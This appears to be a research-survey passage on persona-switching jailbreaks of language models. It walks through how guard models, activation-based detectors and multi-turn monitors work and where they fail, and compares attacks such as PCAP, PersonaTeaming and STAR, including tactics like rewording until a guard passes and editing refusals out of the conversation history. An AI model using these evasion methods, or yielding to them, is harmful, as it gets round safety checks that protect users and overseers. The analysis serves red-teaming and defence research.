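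Guards that check the model's replies are harder to evade with a change of identity. An identity can make a request look innocent, but a reply that gives away the bakery's recipe has to contain the quantities, whether the persona is a retired baker or a cookery teacher. The persona can still change the form of the reply, for example by turning it into dialogue or spreading it over several turns, and a guard trained on plain instructions might not recognise the recipe in that form.

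### Detectors that read the model's internal activity

Some detectors examine the activations that a prompt produces inside the model rather than its text. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained a small classifier on activations from labelled jailbreak and benign prompts, and found that the two kinds became separable in the model's early layers. But the 100 test jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks, so the result is only weak evidence that the classifier would detect unfamiliar personas.

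Such classifiers may be detecting wording rather than harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that they mainly learned how instructions are phrased and which trigger words tend to appear in malicious prompts. Once the researchers controlled for these patterns, the classifiers were poor at telling malicious text from benign text. A persona that changes the phrasing and avoids the usual vocabulary could therefore escape such a classifier just as it could escape a phrase list.

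A detector called JBShield tries to separate the goal from the packaging. As Derya and Sunar (2026) explain in *Revisiting JBShield*, it uses the model's activations at the last token of a prompt, which we can write as $h$, and looks for two directions:

- The toxic direction is the main direction shared by the differences $h(\text{harmful}) - h(\text{harmless})$.
- The jailbreak direction is the main direction shared by the differences $h(\text{jailbreak}) - h(\text{harmful})$, where the jailbreak contains the harmful request.

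JBShield flags a prompt only if both its toxic score and its jailbreak score are high. A change of identity should have little effect on the toxic score, since the goal is the same, and should mostly affect the jailbreak score. But JBShield computes a separate jailbreak direction, and picks a separate layer, for each family of attacks. A persona unlike any of those families might not score highly enough, and then JBShield would not flag the prompt, however toxic the request appeared.

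Derya and Sunar demonstrated the opposite failure. They optimised meaningless text to bring the toxic score below its threshold while the jailbreak score stayed high, and their attacks succeeded 46.2% of the time on average against Llama-3-8B. Their attacker could inspect the model's internals, which a chat user can't do. But the result shows that requiring two signals at once is fragile, because an attacker needs to suppress only one.

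### One turn, one session or several

Any of these detectors can run on one turn, one session or several linked sessions, the three observation scopes that Li and colleagues distinguish.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a formal definition of what a turn-level monitor misses. Let $g(t_i)$ be the risk score of turn $i$ on its own, and $G(t_i \mid S_{1 \ldots i-1})$ its risk score given everything before it. The problem arises when a session as a whole violates policy and

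$$\max_i g(t_i) < \tau \quad \text{but} \quad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1 \ldots i-1}) \geq \theta$$

where $\tau$ and $\theta$ are the alarm thresholds for a turn and a session. In other words, no single turn looks bad enough to stop, but some turn does once the monitor takes the history into account. The cookery lesson at the end of the bakery conversation is such a turn.

Attack conversations tend to become easier to recognise as they go on. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that scores risk across turns. On the first turn, 86% of attack conversations got a middling score, between 2 and 4. The share scoring above 4 was 69.4% on the second turn and 91.9% by the fourth. Part of the rise probably came from attackers making more harmful requests, so it doesn't show how much the conversation history contributed. Scores might rise less if an attacker switched personas without escalating.

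### Counting evidence for the goal

A monitor that sees the whole session can still miss an attack if it adds up the evidence in the wrong way. In the following invented example, five turns each carry 0.4 of evidence for the same harmful goal, and the monitor raises an alarm when a tally reaches 1.5.

| Turn | Persona | Evidence | Tally for this persona | Tally for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
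| 1 | Nurse | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Student | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Novelist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Detective | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | Retired chemist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

If a monitor keeps a separate tally for each persona, no tally ever exceeds 0.4. A monitor that keeps one tally for the goal raises the alarm at turn four, and its tally reaches 2.0 by the end. Few people would build the first monitor deliberately, but a system that starts over whenever the scene changes would behave the same way.

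Averaging the scores doesn't help either. Corll points out that if every turn has the same score, any weighted average equals that score, however many turns there are. The average for the five turns above is 0.4, the same as for a single suspicious message. To take persistence into account, a monitor has to add up evidence across turns in some form.

The example assumes that the monitor can do the most difficult step, which is recognising that five differently worded messages serve one goal. If it attributed the messages to two goals and split the evidence into 0.8 and 1.2, it would raise no alarm.

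Adding up evidence across turns also penalises long conversations. Suppose a real nurse spends 20 turns asking about drug interactions. Because the subject is slightly sensitive, each turn adds 0.1 of evidence for the same harmful goal. Her tally reaches 1.5 at turn 15 and ends at 2.0, like the attacker's. A threshold high enough to let her through would also have let the attacker through.

The standard remedy is to subtract what an ordinary turn would contribute. *SafeDream* (2026) does this with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

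$$G_t = \max(0,\ G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa)$$

Here $\Lambda_t$ is the evidence at turn $t$, which *SafeDream* expresses as log-odds, and $\kappa$ is the average evidence in benign conversations. In the example's simpler units, with $\kappa$ set to 0.1, the nurse's tally stays at zero. The attacker's tally grows by 0.3 a turn and reaches 1.5 at turn five, so the correction delays the alarm by one turn.

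The remedy depends on an accurate baseline. If the operator had estimated $\kappa$ at 0.1 from everyday chats, but the nurse's questions carried 0.2 each, she would still set off the alarm at turn 15. Subtraction also lets evidence fade. With these numbers, three turns of unrelated chat cancel out one suspicious turn, so a patient attacker might never reach the threshold.

### Reading more can make detection worse

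There is some evidence against simply giving a detector the whole session. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs the input with the start of a compliant answer, such as "Sure", and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients with similar directions, so GradSafe measures how close a new gradient is to that shared direction.

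The researchers used 537 multi-turn attacks written by people and 2,000 benign conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign conversation, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each user message alone and keeping the highest score gave an AUC of 0.81. Joining messages in groups of three gave 0.76, and joining all of them gave 0.74. The researchers attribute the lower scores to harmless messages pulling the gradient away from the unsafe direction.

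This is a reason to avoid pasting turns together, which is different from scoring each turn separately and adding up the evidence. The pattern didn't hold for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the full history worked best, although no setting scored above 0.59.

The detector performed much worse against Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocuous questions and gradually narrows them. On successful Crescendo attacks, the AUC was 0.50 for single messages, which is no better than chance, and 0.31 for groups of three, which means the detector tended to rate the attacks as safer than ordinary conversation. The detector read only the user's messages, but the harmful content appeared mainly in the replies. Llama Guard 3, a guard model that normally reads replies as well, also did worse than chance when it saw only the user's messages. A persona-switching attacker whose messages all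 look harmless would presumably pose the same problem, and reading more of those messages wouldn't solve it.

### A hundred rewordings of the same request

A change of identity is one way of rewording a request. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an attacker repeatedly rewords a request to get it past a guard. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection, against Llama-3.1-8B, with one of two guard models checking the prompts.

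They compared three ways of using those attempts. In the first, another model reworded the request each time without changing its meaning. In the second, software scrambled letters, changed capitals and added character noise. In the third, the researchers disguised the request as a code-completion task and sent the same text 100 times.

| Guard and method | Attempts that passed the guard | Behaviours with at least one pass | Behaviours with harmful output |
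|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, rewording | 10.6% | 67 | 26 |
| WildGuard, character noise | 44.7% | 93 | 78 |
| WildGuard, fixed code task | 60.0% | 60 | 58 |
| LlamaGuard-3, rewording | 30.6% | 86 | 52 |
| LlamaGuard-3, character noise | 2.6% | 53 | 16 |
| LlamaGuard-3, fixed code task | 13.2% | 14 | 13 |

WildGuard stopped nearly nine out of ten rewordings, but for 67 of the 100 behaviours at least one rewording got past it, and 26 of the behaviours ended in harmful output. An attacker needs only one success, so the share of rewordings blocked is a misleading measure of protection.

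The figures also show that the attempts weren't like independent rolls of a die. If each had a 10.6% chance of passing, the probability of at least one pass in 100 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.106)^{100} \approx 0.99999$$

and practically every behaviour would have got through. In fact, WildGuard blocked every rewording of 33 behaviours, and the passes were concentrated among the other 67, at an average of about 16 each. So for some goals the guard recognised the request however the attacker put it, while for others it was open to a persistent attacker.

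WildGuard was more robust to rewording than to character noise, while the reverse was true of LlamaGuard-3. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers normalised the text before passing it to WildGuard but ran LlamaGuard-3 as published. They had predicted that rewording would get more behaviours past both guards, but it did so only with LlamaGuard-3. They concluded that a new attempt gives the attacker a new chance only if it varies something that the particular guard is sensitive to.

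WildGuard let through 60% of the attempts that used the fixed code task, a far higher share than of the rewordings, but those successes covered only 60 behaviours because it gives identical prompts the same verdict. With LlamaGuard-3 as the guard, varying the request inside the code task raised the number of behaviours that ended in harmful output from 13 to 57.

If the same applies to identities, ten personas could give an attacker ten chances against a guard that is sensitive to the speaker, but little more than one against a guard that recognises the goal regardless of who asks. The drop in accuracy on professionally framed prompts suggests that some guards are sensitive to the speaker.

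This is an extrapolation, because Zhang and colleagues used no personas. They also sent each attempt as a separate message with no history, which helps the attacker because neither the model nor the guard had access to the earlier failures. WildGuard blocked about 89 of every 100 rewordings. If those attempts had all been in one session, a session-level monitor could have flagged the attack long before a rewording worked.

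### Is switching itself a warning sign?

If few honest users change identity several times in one conversation, a defender could look for repeated changes. Switching would then make the attacker easier to catch with a detector that checks the whole session, even though it would help evade one that checks each turn separately.

Corll's proxy works partly on this principle. Its score for a whole conversation starts with the score of the most suspicious turn, then adds 0.45 times the share of turns that match any category and 0.15 for each category beyond the first. The proxy blocks the conversation if the score reaches 0.7. Suppose three out of four turns match a category with a weight of 0.3. If all three match the same category, the score is $0.3 + 0.75 \times 0.45 \approx 0.64$, and the conversation continues. If one of them matches a different category with the same weight, the added variety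 raises the score to 0.79, and the proxy blocks the conversation.

The bonus counts tactics rather than identities, though, so an attacker who moves from a claim of authority to a role assignment triggers it, but one who assigns five roles in a row doesn't.

The full method caught 534 of 588 attack conversations, or 90.8%, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 benign ones. Corll built nearly all the attacks by combining sentences from published adversarial prompts that fitted the detector's categories, so the detection rate is probably higher than it would be against real attacks.

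Mishra and colleagues use a more general signal, semantic drift, which measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's original purpose. A sudden change of persona would probably register as drift, but so would an ordinary change of subject. A simple weighted sum of drift and two other signals achieved an AUC of only about 0.60 on their reworded benchmark.

The main objection to treating switching as suspicious is that honest users do it too. Someone practising for a job interview may ask the model to play the interviewer, then a career coach, then a sceptical manager. A novelist may use a dozen characters in an afternoon. People also reveal more about themselves over time, and a user who mentions being a nurse at turn two and a mother at turn six may well be both. The false alarms in Corll's test came from conversations like these, including role-play and creative writing with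 authority figures. Sheta and colleagues also found role-play safety tests and jailbreak templates in their sample of supposedly benign chats. A threshold they set using clean synthetic conversations flagged 8.7% of those conversations but 90.9% of the real ones.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms if attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations were attacks and Corll's rates held, the proxy would catch about 91 attacks and wrongly flag about 1,200 innocent conversations. Only one alarm in 14 would be genuine. That might be acceptable if an alarm triggers a closer check by a better model, but not if it ends the conversation.

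A more specific signal would be a change of identity that follows a refusal and leads back to the same request. The novelist's characters mostly want different things, whereas the customer, the employee and the pupil all wanted the recipe. Some honest users would still trigger it, such as a nurse who mentions her job only after the model has refused. To use this signal, the monitor would have to recognise the same goal after the identity changes, and if it can do that, it may not need to count identities.

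## Does trying many identities find more failures than using one?

An attacker who tries more identities also makes more attempts, and extra attempts raise the chance of success even if the identities make no difference. Most published comparisons change both the number of identities and the number of attempts.

### What repetition achieves by itself

Suppose an attacker tries $k$ identities in separate sessions, each with the same probability $p$ of getting a harmful answer. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

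$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.10$ and $k = 6$, this is about 47%. The formula also holds if the attacker sends the same message six times under one identity, because the model draws each reply at random.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B. These requests had a success rate of zero in their main benchmark, but when they sampled 100 replies to each, half of the requests got at least one reply that the judge counted as harmful. If all the requests were equally difficult, a success rate of 0.7% per attempt would produce this result. However, some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated, and the chance of a false positive rises with the number of replies judged.

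Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled 50 replies to each of 160 plain prompts, again from Llama 2 7B, at a setting that makes the replies highly random. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study of the same prompts had reported 31% for single replies and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, with most of the other methods below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and some of the prompts weren't really harmful, so the 83% is a poor measure of danger. But it suggests that a method that uses 50 attempts has to beat 50 plain repeats before anyone can attribute its success to more than repetition.

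The number of attempts can change which attack looks best. On another model, Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared repeated rewording with a single prompt that sets up a fictional scene with several characters. Rewording led by 32 percentage points with up to 25 replies, against one for the fictional scene. With up to five replies each, rewording trailed by 50 points.

### When identities fail on the same requests

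The formula overstates the benefit if some requests are much harder than others. In each of these invented cases, an identity succeeds 10% of the time on average:

| How the chances are spread | Requests that succeed at least once in six attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 10% chance | 47% |
| Half have a 20% chance, half have none | 37% |
| One in ten always succeeds, the rest never do | 10% |

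In the last case, all six identities succeed on the same requests and fail on the same requests, so the last five add nothing.

The same effect makes the gains shrink as attempts accumulate. For a single request, the probability that every attempt fails is $(1-p)^k$, which falls by the same factor each time. Across many requests, the easy ones succeed early and the hard ones remain, so the average improves much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses jailbreak results that follow roughly

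$$-\log(\text{success rate}) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. If $b$ is 0.5, for example, halving the left-hand side takes four times as many attempts, however many the attacker has already made. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also derives slow gains from unequal chances, but finds that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law.

Extra identities help most when they find different failures. *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (2025) used nine personas to look for software bugs, and only about 12% of the bugs were found by more than one persona. But those personas were looking for different things. The security testers found most of the injection flaws, and the accessibility testers found problems with navigation and labels. The personas in a jailbreak all seek the same answer, so their results may overlap much more.

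### How PCAP searches

The largest reported gains from multiple identities come from *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (Morasso, Halimi and colleagues, 2026), which builds on an existing method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP).

TAP uses one model to attack another. In each round, the attacking model writes three variations of each surviving prompt, and a filter removes any that have drifted from the goal. The target answers the rest, an evaluator scores the answers out of 10, and the ten best prompts go on to the next round. The search stops when an answer scores 10, or after ten rounds.

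PCAP adds three things:

- A model generates personas, each with an age, a job, a life story and areas of expertise. It writes a benign and a morally dubious character each time, and the researchers use only the dubious one.
- Another model restates the harmful goal as something that the persona might plausibly want.
- Each persona gets a small set of strategy cards. A card describes one tactic, such as role-play, a historical setting or deliberate misspelling, with two examples and a short explanation of why it works.

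The researchers then run a separate TAP search for each persona, six in the main experiment, and stop when one succeeds. The attacking model writes in the persona's voice, so the personas are mostly identities the attacker claims. The target takes on a persona only when a prompt uses a tactic such as role-play.

Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, so the experiment tests many identities in parallel rather than switching between them within one conversation. The researchers list multi-turn conversations as future work.

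### The gain in success, and its price

The target was GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the goals were 50 requests from AdvBench. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Attacking model | Success, TAP | Success, PCAP | Queries per goal, TAP | Queries per goal, PCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 97.3% | 56 | 90 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 98.7% | 37 | 169 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 98.0% | 69 | 136 |
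| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 100% | 30 | 88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% | 99.3% | 53 | 99 |

GPT-OSS 120B was also the evaluator. Its agreement with one human annotator was reasonable but far from perfect, with a kappa of 0.65 (1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

PCAP looks efficient with Llama as the attacker, since success rose by 40 points with 60% more queries. With Granite 3.3 8B, success rose by 10 points while the number of queries more than quadrupled.

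A tester could also use the extra queries to restart TAP whenever it fails. If every goal had the same 57.7% chance of success in each search with the Llama attacker, up to three searches per goal would succeed on 92% of the goals and use an average of 90 queries, the same number as PCAP. Under the same assumption of equal chances, allowing one restart with the Granite 8B attacker would match PCAP's 98.7% success rate with about 41 queries instead of 169.

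These estimates are generous to TAP because some goals are harder than others. If each of the 50 goals independently had a 57.7% chance of success, the overall rate would typically vary by about 7 points between runs. The standard deviation across the three runs was only 1.15 points, so TAP probably failed on mostly the same goals each time. If so, restarting would have rescued fewer goals than the estimate assumes, and something PCAP added did help with goals on which TAP had failed. A companion paper, *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, projects the yield of several parallel TAP runs from TAP's most efficient result, but a projection can't show which goals those runs would have rescued.

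### Mostly the strategy cards

To find out which addition mattered, the researchers tested TAP with only the strategy cards and with only the personas. The cards alone raised success by 34.7 points with the Llama attacker and 7.3 points with Granite 8B, compared with 37.0 and 9.9 points for full PCAP. So most of the gain came from giving the attacking model a wider choice of tactics, and the personas and extra searches added two or three points.

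The personas mainly increased the number of different prompts that worked. Adding them without the cards produced 1.42 more successful prompts per goal with the Llama attacker and 0.42 more with Granite 8B. But this measure favours any method that runs several searches. TAP stops at its first success, so it seldom finds much more than one working prompt per goal, whereas six parallel searches can each find one. Six searches without personas might have produced much of the same increase.

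The number of personas mattered most when Granite 8B was the attacking model. With two cards per persona, it succeeded on 87.3% of goals using three personas, no better than TAP without personas. Its success rate rose to 98.7% with six personas and 100% with nine. The other attacking models had already reached about 95% with three, so adding more could help only a little.

PCAP also makes a change to standard TAP that is unrelated to identity. It removes the instruction for the attacking model to aim for a reply with a particular affirmative opening. In a version of PCAP that kept this instruction, Granite 8B as the attacker succeeded on only 81.2% of goals and used 262 queries per goal, both worse than plain TAP. So for that attacker, at least, PCAP's gain over TAP depended on removing the instruction as well as on the personas and cards.

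### Were the attempts really different?

A success rate over many attempts is meaningful only if the attempts really differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends checking this by counting the distinct replies they produce.

PCAP's prompts for the same goal were moderately varied. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.62 and 0.67, below the 0.75 threshold the researchers used for near-duplicates. Its successful prompts also used a wider range of tactics than TAP's, which relied heavily on role-play. This wider range is partly built in, because PCAP gives different personas different tactics.

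But different biographies often led to similar attacks. When the researchers discarded candidates that were too similar to another, they removed 35% of the Llama attacker's candidates per round and 44% of Granite 8B's. For Llama, this cut the queries from 90 to 62 per goal and lowered success only from 97.3% to 94.6%. For Granite 8B, success fell from 98.7% to 87.3%, so small differences in wording between apparent duplicates sometimes mattered.

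### Getting past guard models

The researchers also ran all the prompts, including the failures, through two guard models. The success rates below come from their counts:

| Attacking model | Passed Granite Guardian 3.3 | Passed Llama Guard 3 | Succeeded against GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4% | 55.3% | 6.5% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 14.1% | 31.9% | 3.7% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 22.2% | 29.4% | 4.7% |
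| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 45.7% | 8.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.4% | 53.0% | 5.2% |

The last column shows how much of PCAP's success comes from making many attempts. Only 6.5% of the Llama attacker's prompts worked, yet it succeeded on 97.3% of the goals. If each of 90 independent attempts has a 6.5% chance of working, the formula gives a 99.8% chance that at least one will.

Some of the prompts that passed a guard may no longer have asked for anything harmful. But of the 2,090 prompts that worked against GPT-OSS 120B, 71% also passed Granite Guardian and 82% passed Llama Guard, so placing either guard in front of the model would have stopped fewer than a third of them.

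These figures can't show that varied identities are better at evading guards, because the researchers didn't run prompts from a single fixed persona, or from plain TAP, through the same guards. The experiments with WildGuard and LlamaGuard-3 showed that rewording alone can get requests past a guard, and PCAP's prompts are reworded as well as written in character.

### One good persona against 200

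PCAP's extra identities came with extra queries. PersonaTeaming offers a fairer comparison between one identity and many, because it counts success per prompt.

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added a persona to the rewriting step of RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites harmful prompts according to a category of risk and a style of attack. Two of the fixed personas were experts (a political strategist and a historical revisionist), and two were everyday users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other conditions, a model kept inventing personas to suit the prompt, and a new persona replaced the current one if it scored at least as well for suitability. Each condition ran for 200 rounds of ten prompts. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers.

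The later paper, *PersonaTeaming*, extended the test to six target models. Diversity here runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the prompts share fewer words:

| Condition | Success, GPT-4o | Success, mean of six models | Diversity, mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 11% | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 21.0% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% | 0.58 |
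| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated everyday users | 15% | 16.0% | 0.67 |

Generating many experts made the prompts more diverse but not more successful. One fixed persona, the historical revisionist, beat the generated experts on average and on five of the six models (all but Gemini 2.5 Pro). In the GPT-4o experiment, the generator produced 200 different experts. Deng and colleagues suggest that the generated experts' result averages over strong and weak personas. The six-model figures fit that explanation, since the two handwritten experts averaged 23.4% and the generated ones 22.3%.

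The same pattern holds for the share of rounds with at least one success. On GPT-4o, that share was 78% for the revisionist, 47% for the generated experts and 44% with no persona. If the ten prompts in a round had succeeded independently, the generated experts' 23% success rate would have given 93% of rounds at least one success. Their successes were heavily concentrated in certain rounds, so extra attempts in a round helped much less than independent attempts would have.

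However, a tester usually doesn't know in advance which persona will work best. The revisionist was the best of only four, and everyday personas did slightly worse on average than no persona. Generating many experts is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a bad choice. It also covers a wider range of failures, which matters more to a developer who wants to find many kinds than to an attacker who needs only one.

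The revisionist's success may not have come from its identity either, since it tended to move requests into the past, and historical settings were already a known tactic. *PersonaTeaming* attributes the experts' higher success to their stated motives and skills, and the everyday users' diversity to their personal circumstances. But the political strategist's description, for example, lists manipulation among its skills, so it supplies a strategy as well as an identity. In PCAP's ablation, too, tactics did most to raise success, while identities did most to add variety.

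### What human testers made of the tool

*PersonaTeaming* also describes a study in which 11 people who test AI systems for a living wrote their own personas and used a model to turn them into attacks. All but one wrote a persona based on themselves. Participants were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when writing in the first person, and one reported holding back because "I" felt too close.

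The participants liked the results. They found the prompts surprising, even though they had written the personas themselves, and more natural than prompts based on fixed categories. They also found some unrealistic, and one participant thought that most sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member of it. Several used the suggestions for new ideas when they were stuck, without following them closely.

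Participants who wrote more personas tended to have fewer successful attacks ($r = -0.68$), while those who made more further edits to the prompts tended to have more ($r = 0.79$). The participant who wrote the most personas made only three edits and had no successes. Another wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times.

These correlations are weak evidence because they come from only 11 people, recruited through the researchers' own contacts. The persona session lasted about half an hour, so writing more personas left less time to improve prompts. More skilful participants may also have preferred editing prompts to writing new personas.

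## Does changing identity within a conversation work better than keeping one?

No published experiment appears to have put the same harmful requests to the same model while keeping one identity in some conversations and changing it repeatedly in others. In the closest experiment, from *PersonaTeaming*, the best fixed persona did slightly better than a series of generated ones, but the persona changed between separate prompts rather than within a conversation. The indirect evidence leans towards keeping one identity, but most of it comes from models with no detector in front of them, where switching is least useful.

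### What switching gains and what it gives up

An attacker might switch personas to avoid sending a turn-level detector the same kind of message twice, or to get around an earlier refusal. Suppose the bakery's assistant has told a customer that the recipe is secret. If the customer asks again, the consistent reply is another refusal. If the user then claims to be an employee who has lost the recipe card, the earlier refusal doesn't obviously apply. A new persona may not need a long build-up, since *The Assistant Axis* found that a model's internal position depends mainly on the latest message.

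The argument for keeping one identity is that each request can build on earlier turns. A user posing as a pupil who has had lessons on flour and fermentation can ask about quantities as the obvious next step, and the model's earlier answers are precedents for giving another. If the pupil becomes a health inspector, the lessons no longer explain the question. The history also still contains any earlier refusals, along with evidence that the user has changed identity.

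The disagreement comes down to how much of the history still counts after the change. Let $b$ be the help that the attacker gets from earlier useful replies, and $c$ the harm from earlier refusals. After a switch, a share $\alpha$ of the help and a share $\beta$ of the harm remain. If the new identity is as plausible as the old one, switching is better than staying when

$$\alpha b - \beta c > b - c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad (1-\beta)\,c > (1-\alpha)\,b$$

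Switching identity risks nothing if the assistant has refused twice and revealed nothing, because $b$ is then zero, but it risks a lot if the assistant has already explained most of the method.

The attacker can also open a new session, which removes both $b$ and $c$. Switching inside a session beats a fresh start only if the help that survives the switch outweighs the refusals that survive it ($\alpha b > \beta c$). So if the assistant has revealed nothing, starting again is at least as good as switching. Nobody seems to have measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$, but several experiments provide evidence about $b$ and $c$.

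### One role from start to finish

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, built an attack around a role that never changes. They call it STAR, and they present it as a way of studying how safety fails over a conversation. At each turn, the target model receives

$$p_t = [\rho] \oplus [H_{t-1}] \oplus [q_t]$$

where $\rho$ is the role, $H_{t-1}$ is the history, $q_t$ is the new question and $\oplus$ joins them together. The role is a professional with a respectable reason to be interested in the subject. In the published examples, the history reads as a series of scenes about this character, so the role isn't clearly a claim about the user or a persona for the model.

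A helper model invents the role and rewords the harmful request in milder terms, keeping the one of five rewordings closest in meaning to the original. GPT-4o scores each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the helper uses the score to write the next question. The attack succeeds if any reply scores 5 within seven turns.

The researchers ran STAR on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench and compared it with other attacks. One of these, *X-Teaming* (2025), uses several cooperating models to plan, carry out and revise an attack. Another, ActorAttack, approaches the goal through a choice of framings, each with its own chain of reasoning. CodeAttack hides the request in code and sends it in a single turn.

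| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 70.5% | 39.5% | – | 46.0% | 66.0% |
| Crescendo | 46.0% | 50.0% | – | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| ActorAttack | 84.5% | 66.5% | 42.1% | 79.0% | 85.0% |
| X-Teaming | 94.3% | 67.9% | 87.4% | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| STAR | 94.5% | 74.0% | 96.1% | 89.0% | 85.5% |

STAR came first on every model, but each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, so its leads on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B are negligible. Most of the X-Teaming figures also come from that attack's own paper, and the researchers reran it only on Llama 3 8B. On a second set of 100 requests, from JailbreakBench, STAR's lead was clearer on Llama 3 8B (94% against 85.5%) and Gemini (100% against 86%), but still small on GPT-4o (96% against 94%).

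All five models are now old, but the results show that an attacker can succeed nearly every time without changing identity. It is unclear whether keeping one role contributed to that success, because STAR differs from rival methods in several other ways.

One of those differences is especially important here. When a reply scored 1 or 2, the researchers didn't store it. They stored

$$H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(p_t, \hat{r}_t)\}$$

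where $\hat{r}_t$ is a harmless substitute that keeps the conversation going. The target model therefore never saw its own refusals. An ordinary chat user can't do this, because the service keeps the record of what the model replied. A developer who sends the whole history with every request can.

One of the main reasons to switch identity is to escape an earlier refusal, and STAR got the same benefit by editing refusals out of the conversation history. Its headline success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a constant role works when the refusals are left in.

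### What the role and the history contributed

The researchers removed one part of STAR at a time and tested each version on Llama 3 8B with the JailbreakBench requests. The full attack had succeeded on 94% of the requests.

| Part removed | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation history | 25.5 points |
| Retries after a setback | 19.7 points |
| The role | 17.8 points |
| Adjusting to the trend in scores | 14.7 points |
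| Milder wording | 11.6 points |

Without the history, each turn became a fresh request, and success fell to roughly two thirds. Earlier replies therefore raised the attack's success rate by about 25 points on this model, which is a rough estimate of $b$, so most of the attack's success didn't depend on build-up across turns.

Comparing results with and without retries gives an upper limit for $c$. Normally, if a reply scored lower than the one before, the attacker could try up to three alternatives before adding anything to the history. Without retries, refusals stayed in the history and success fell by about 20 points. Some of that fall must come from having fewer attempts, so the refusals lowered success by less than 20 points. The attack still worked on about 74% of the requests, so an attacker who keeps one role can succeed often even when some refusals remain in the history.

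In these figures, $b$ is somewhat larger than $c$, so if a change of identity weakened both equally, keeping one identity would work slightly better than switching. But the figures come from one small model, and a modest difference between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would reverse the result.

The 17.8-point benefit of the role comes from comparing one constant role with no role, so it doesn't measure the effect of keeping the role constant. An attacker who used a different professional role at each turn would still have a role, and might keep all of that benefit or lose some of it. A third condition, with roles of equal quality that changed between turns, would have answered whether switching works better than keeping one role.

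Another set of tests kept the final question fixed and altered the history before it. Shuffling the scenes or cutting each one to a fraction of its length substantially reduced compliance. Keeping only the last two scenes worked worse than keeping only the last one, which the researchers attribute to middle scenes becoming noise without the opening that set them up. A change of identity could have a similar effect by leaving the earlier turns without a purpose, although every scene in these tests belonged to the same story.

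The researchers also inserted a refusal at the beginning, middle or end of the history. Compliance fell each time, and it fell most when the refusal came late or replaced the opening scene. An attacker who switches identity in response to a refusal also has a late refusal in the history, immediately before the new identity. The results confirm that $c$ is real, but they don't measure how much of it a new identity would cancel, because the identity didn't change.

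### Most of the internal shift came at once

In the same paper, Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how far Llama 3 8B's activations pointed in a direction closely tied to refusing during an attack. Earlier work had found such a direction in a model's activations and shown that suppressing it eliminates refusals. At the final layer, the projection onto this direction was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after STAR's first turn, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third.

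The projection fell at every turn, which the researchers describe as a steady drift away from refusal, but 94% of the fall came in the first turn, which introduced the role and the milder wording. Conversations produced by X-Teaming and ActorAttack kept clearly positive projections, so the model stayed closer to refusing.

In their two-dimensional map of the model's states, STAR's conversations jumped straight from the refusal region to the compliance region and then moved in small steps, while those of the other two attacks stayed near the boundary and repeatedly drifted back. Such maps distort distances, so the projections are better evidence. In a further analysis, the model's state at the character's name strongly predicted whether it would comply.

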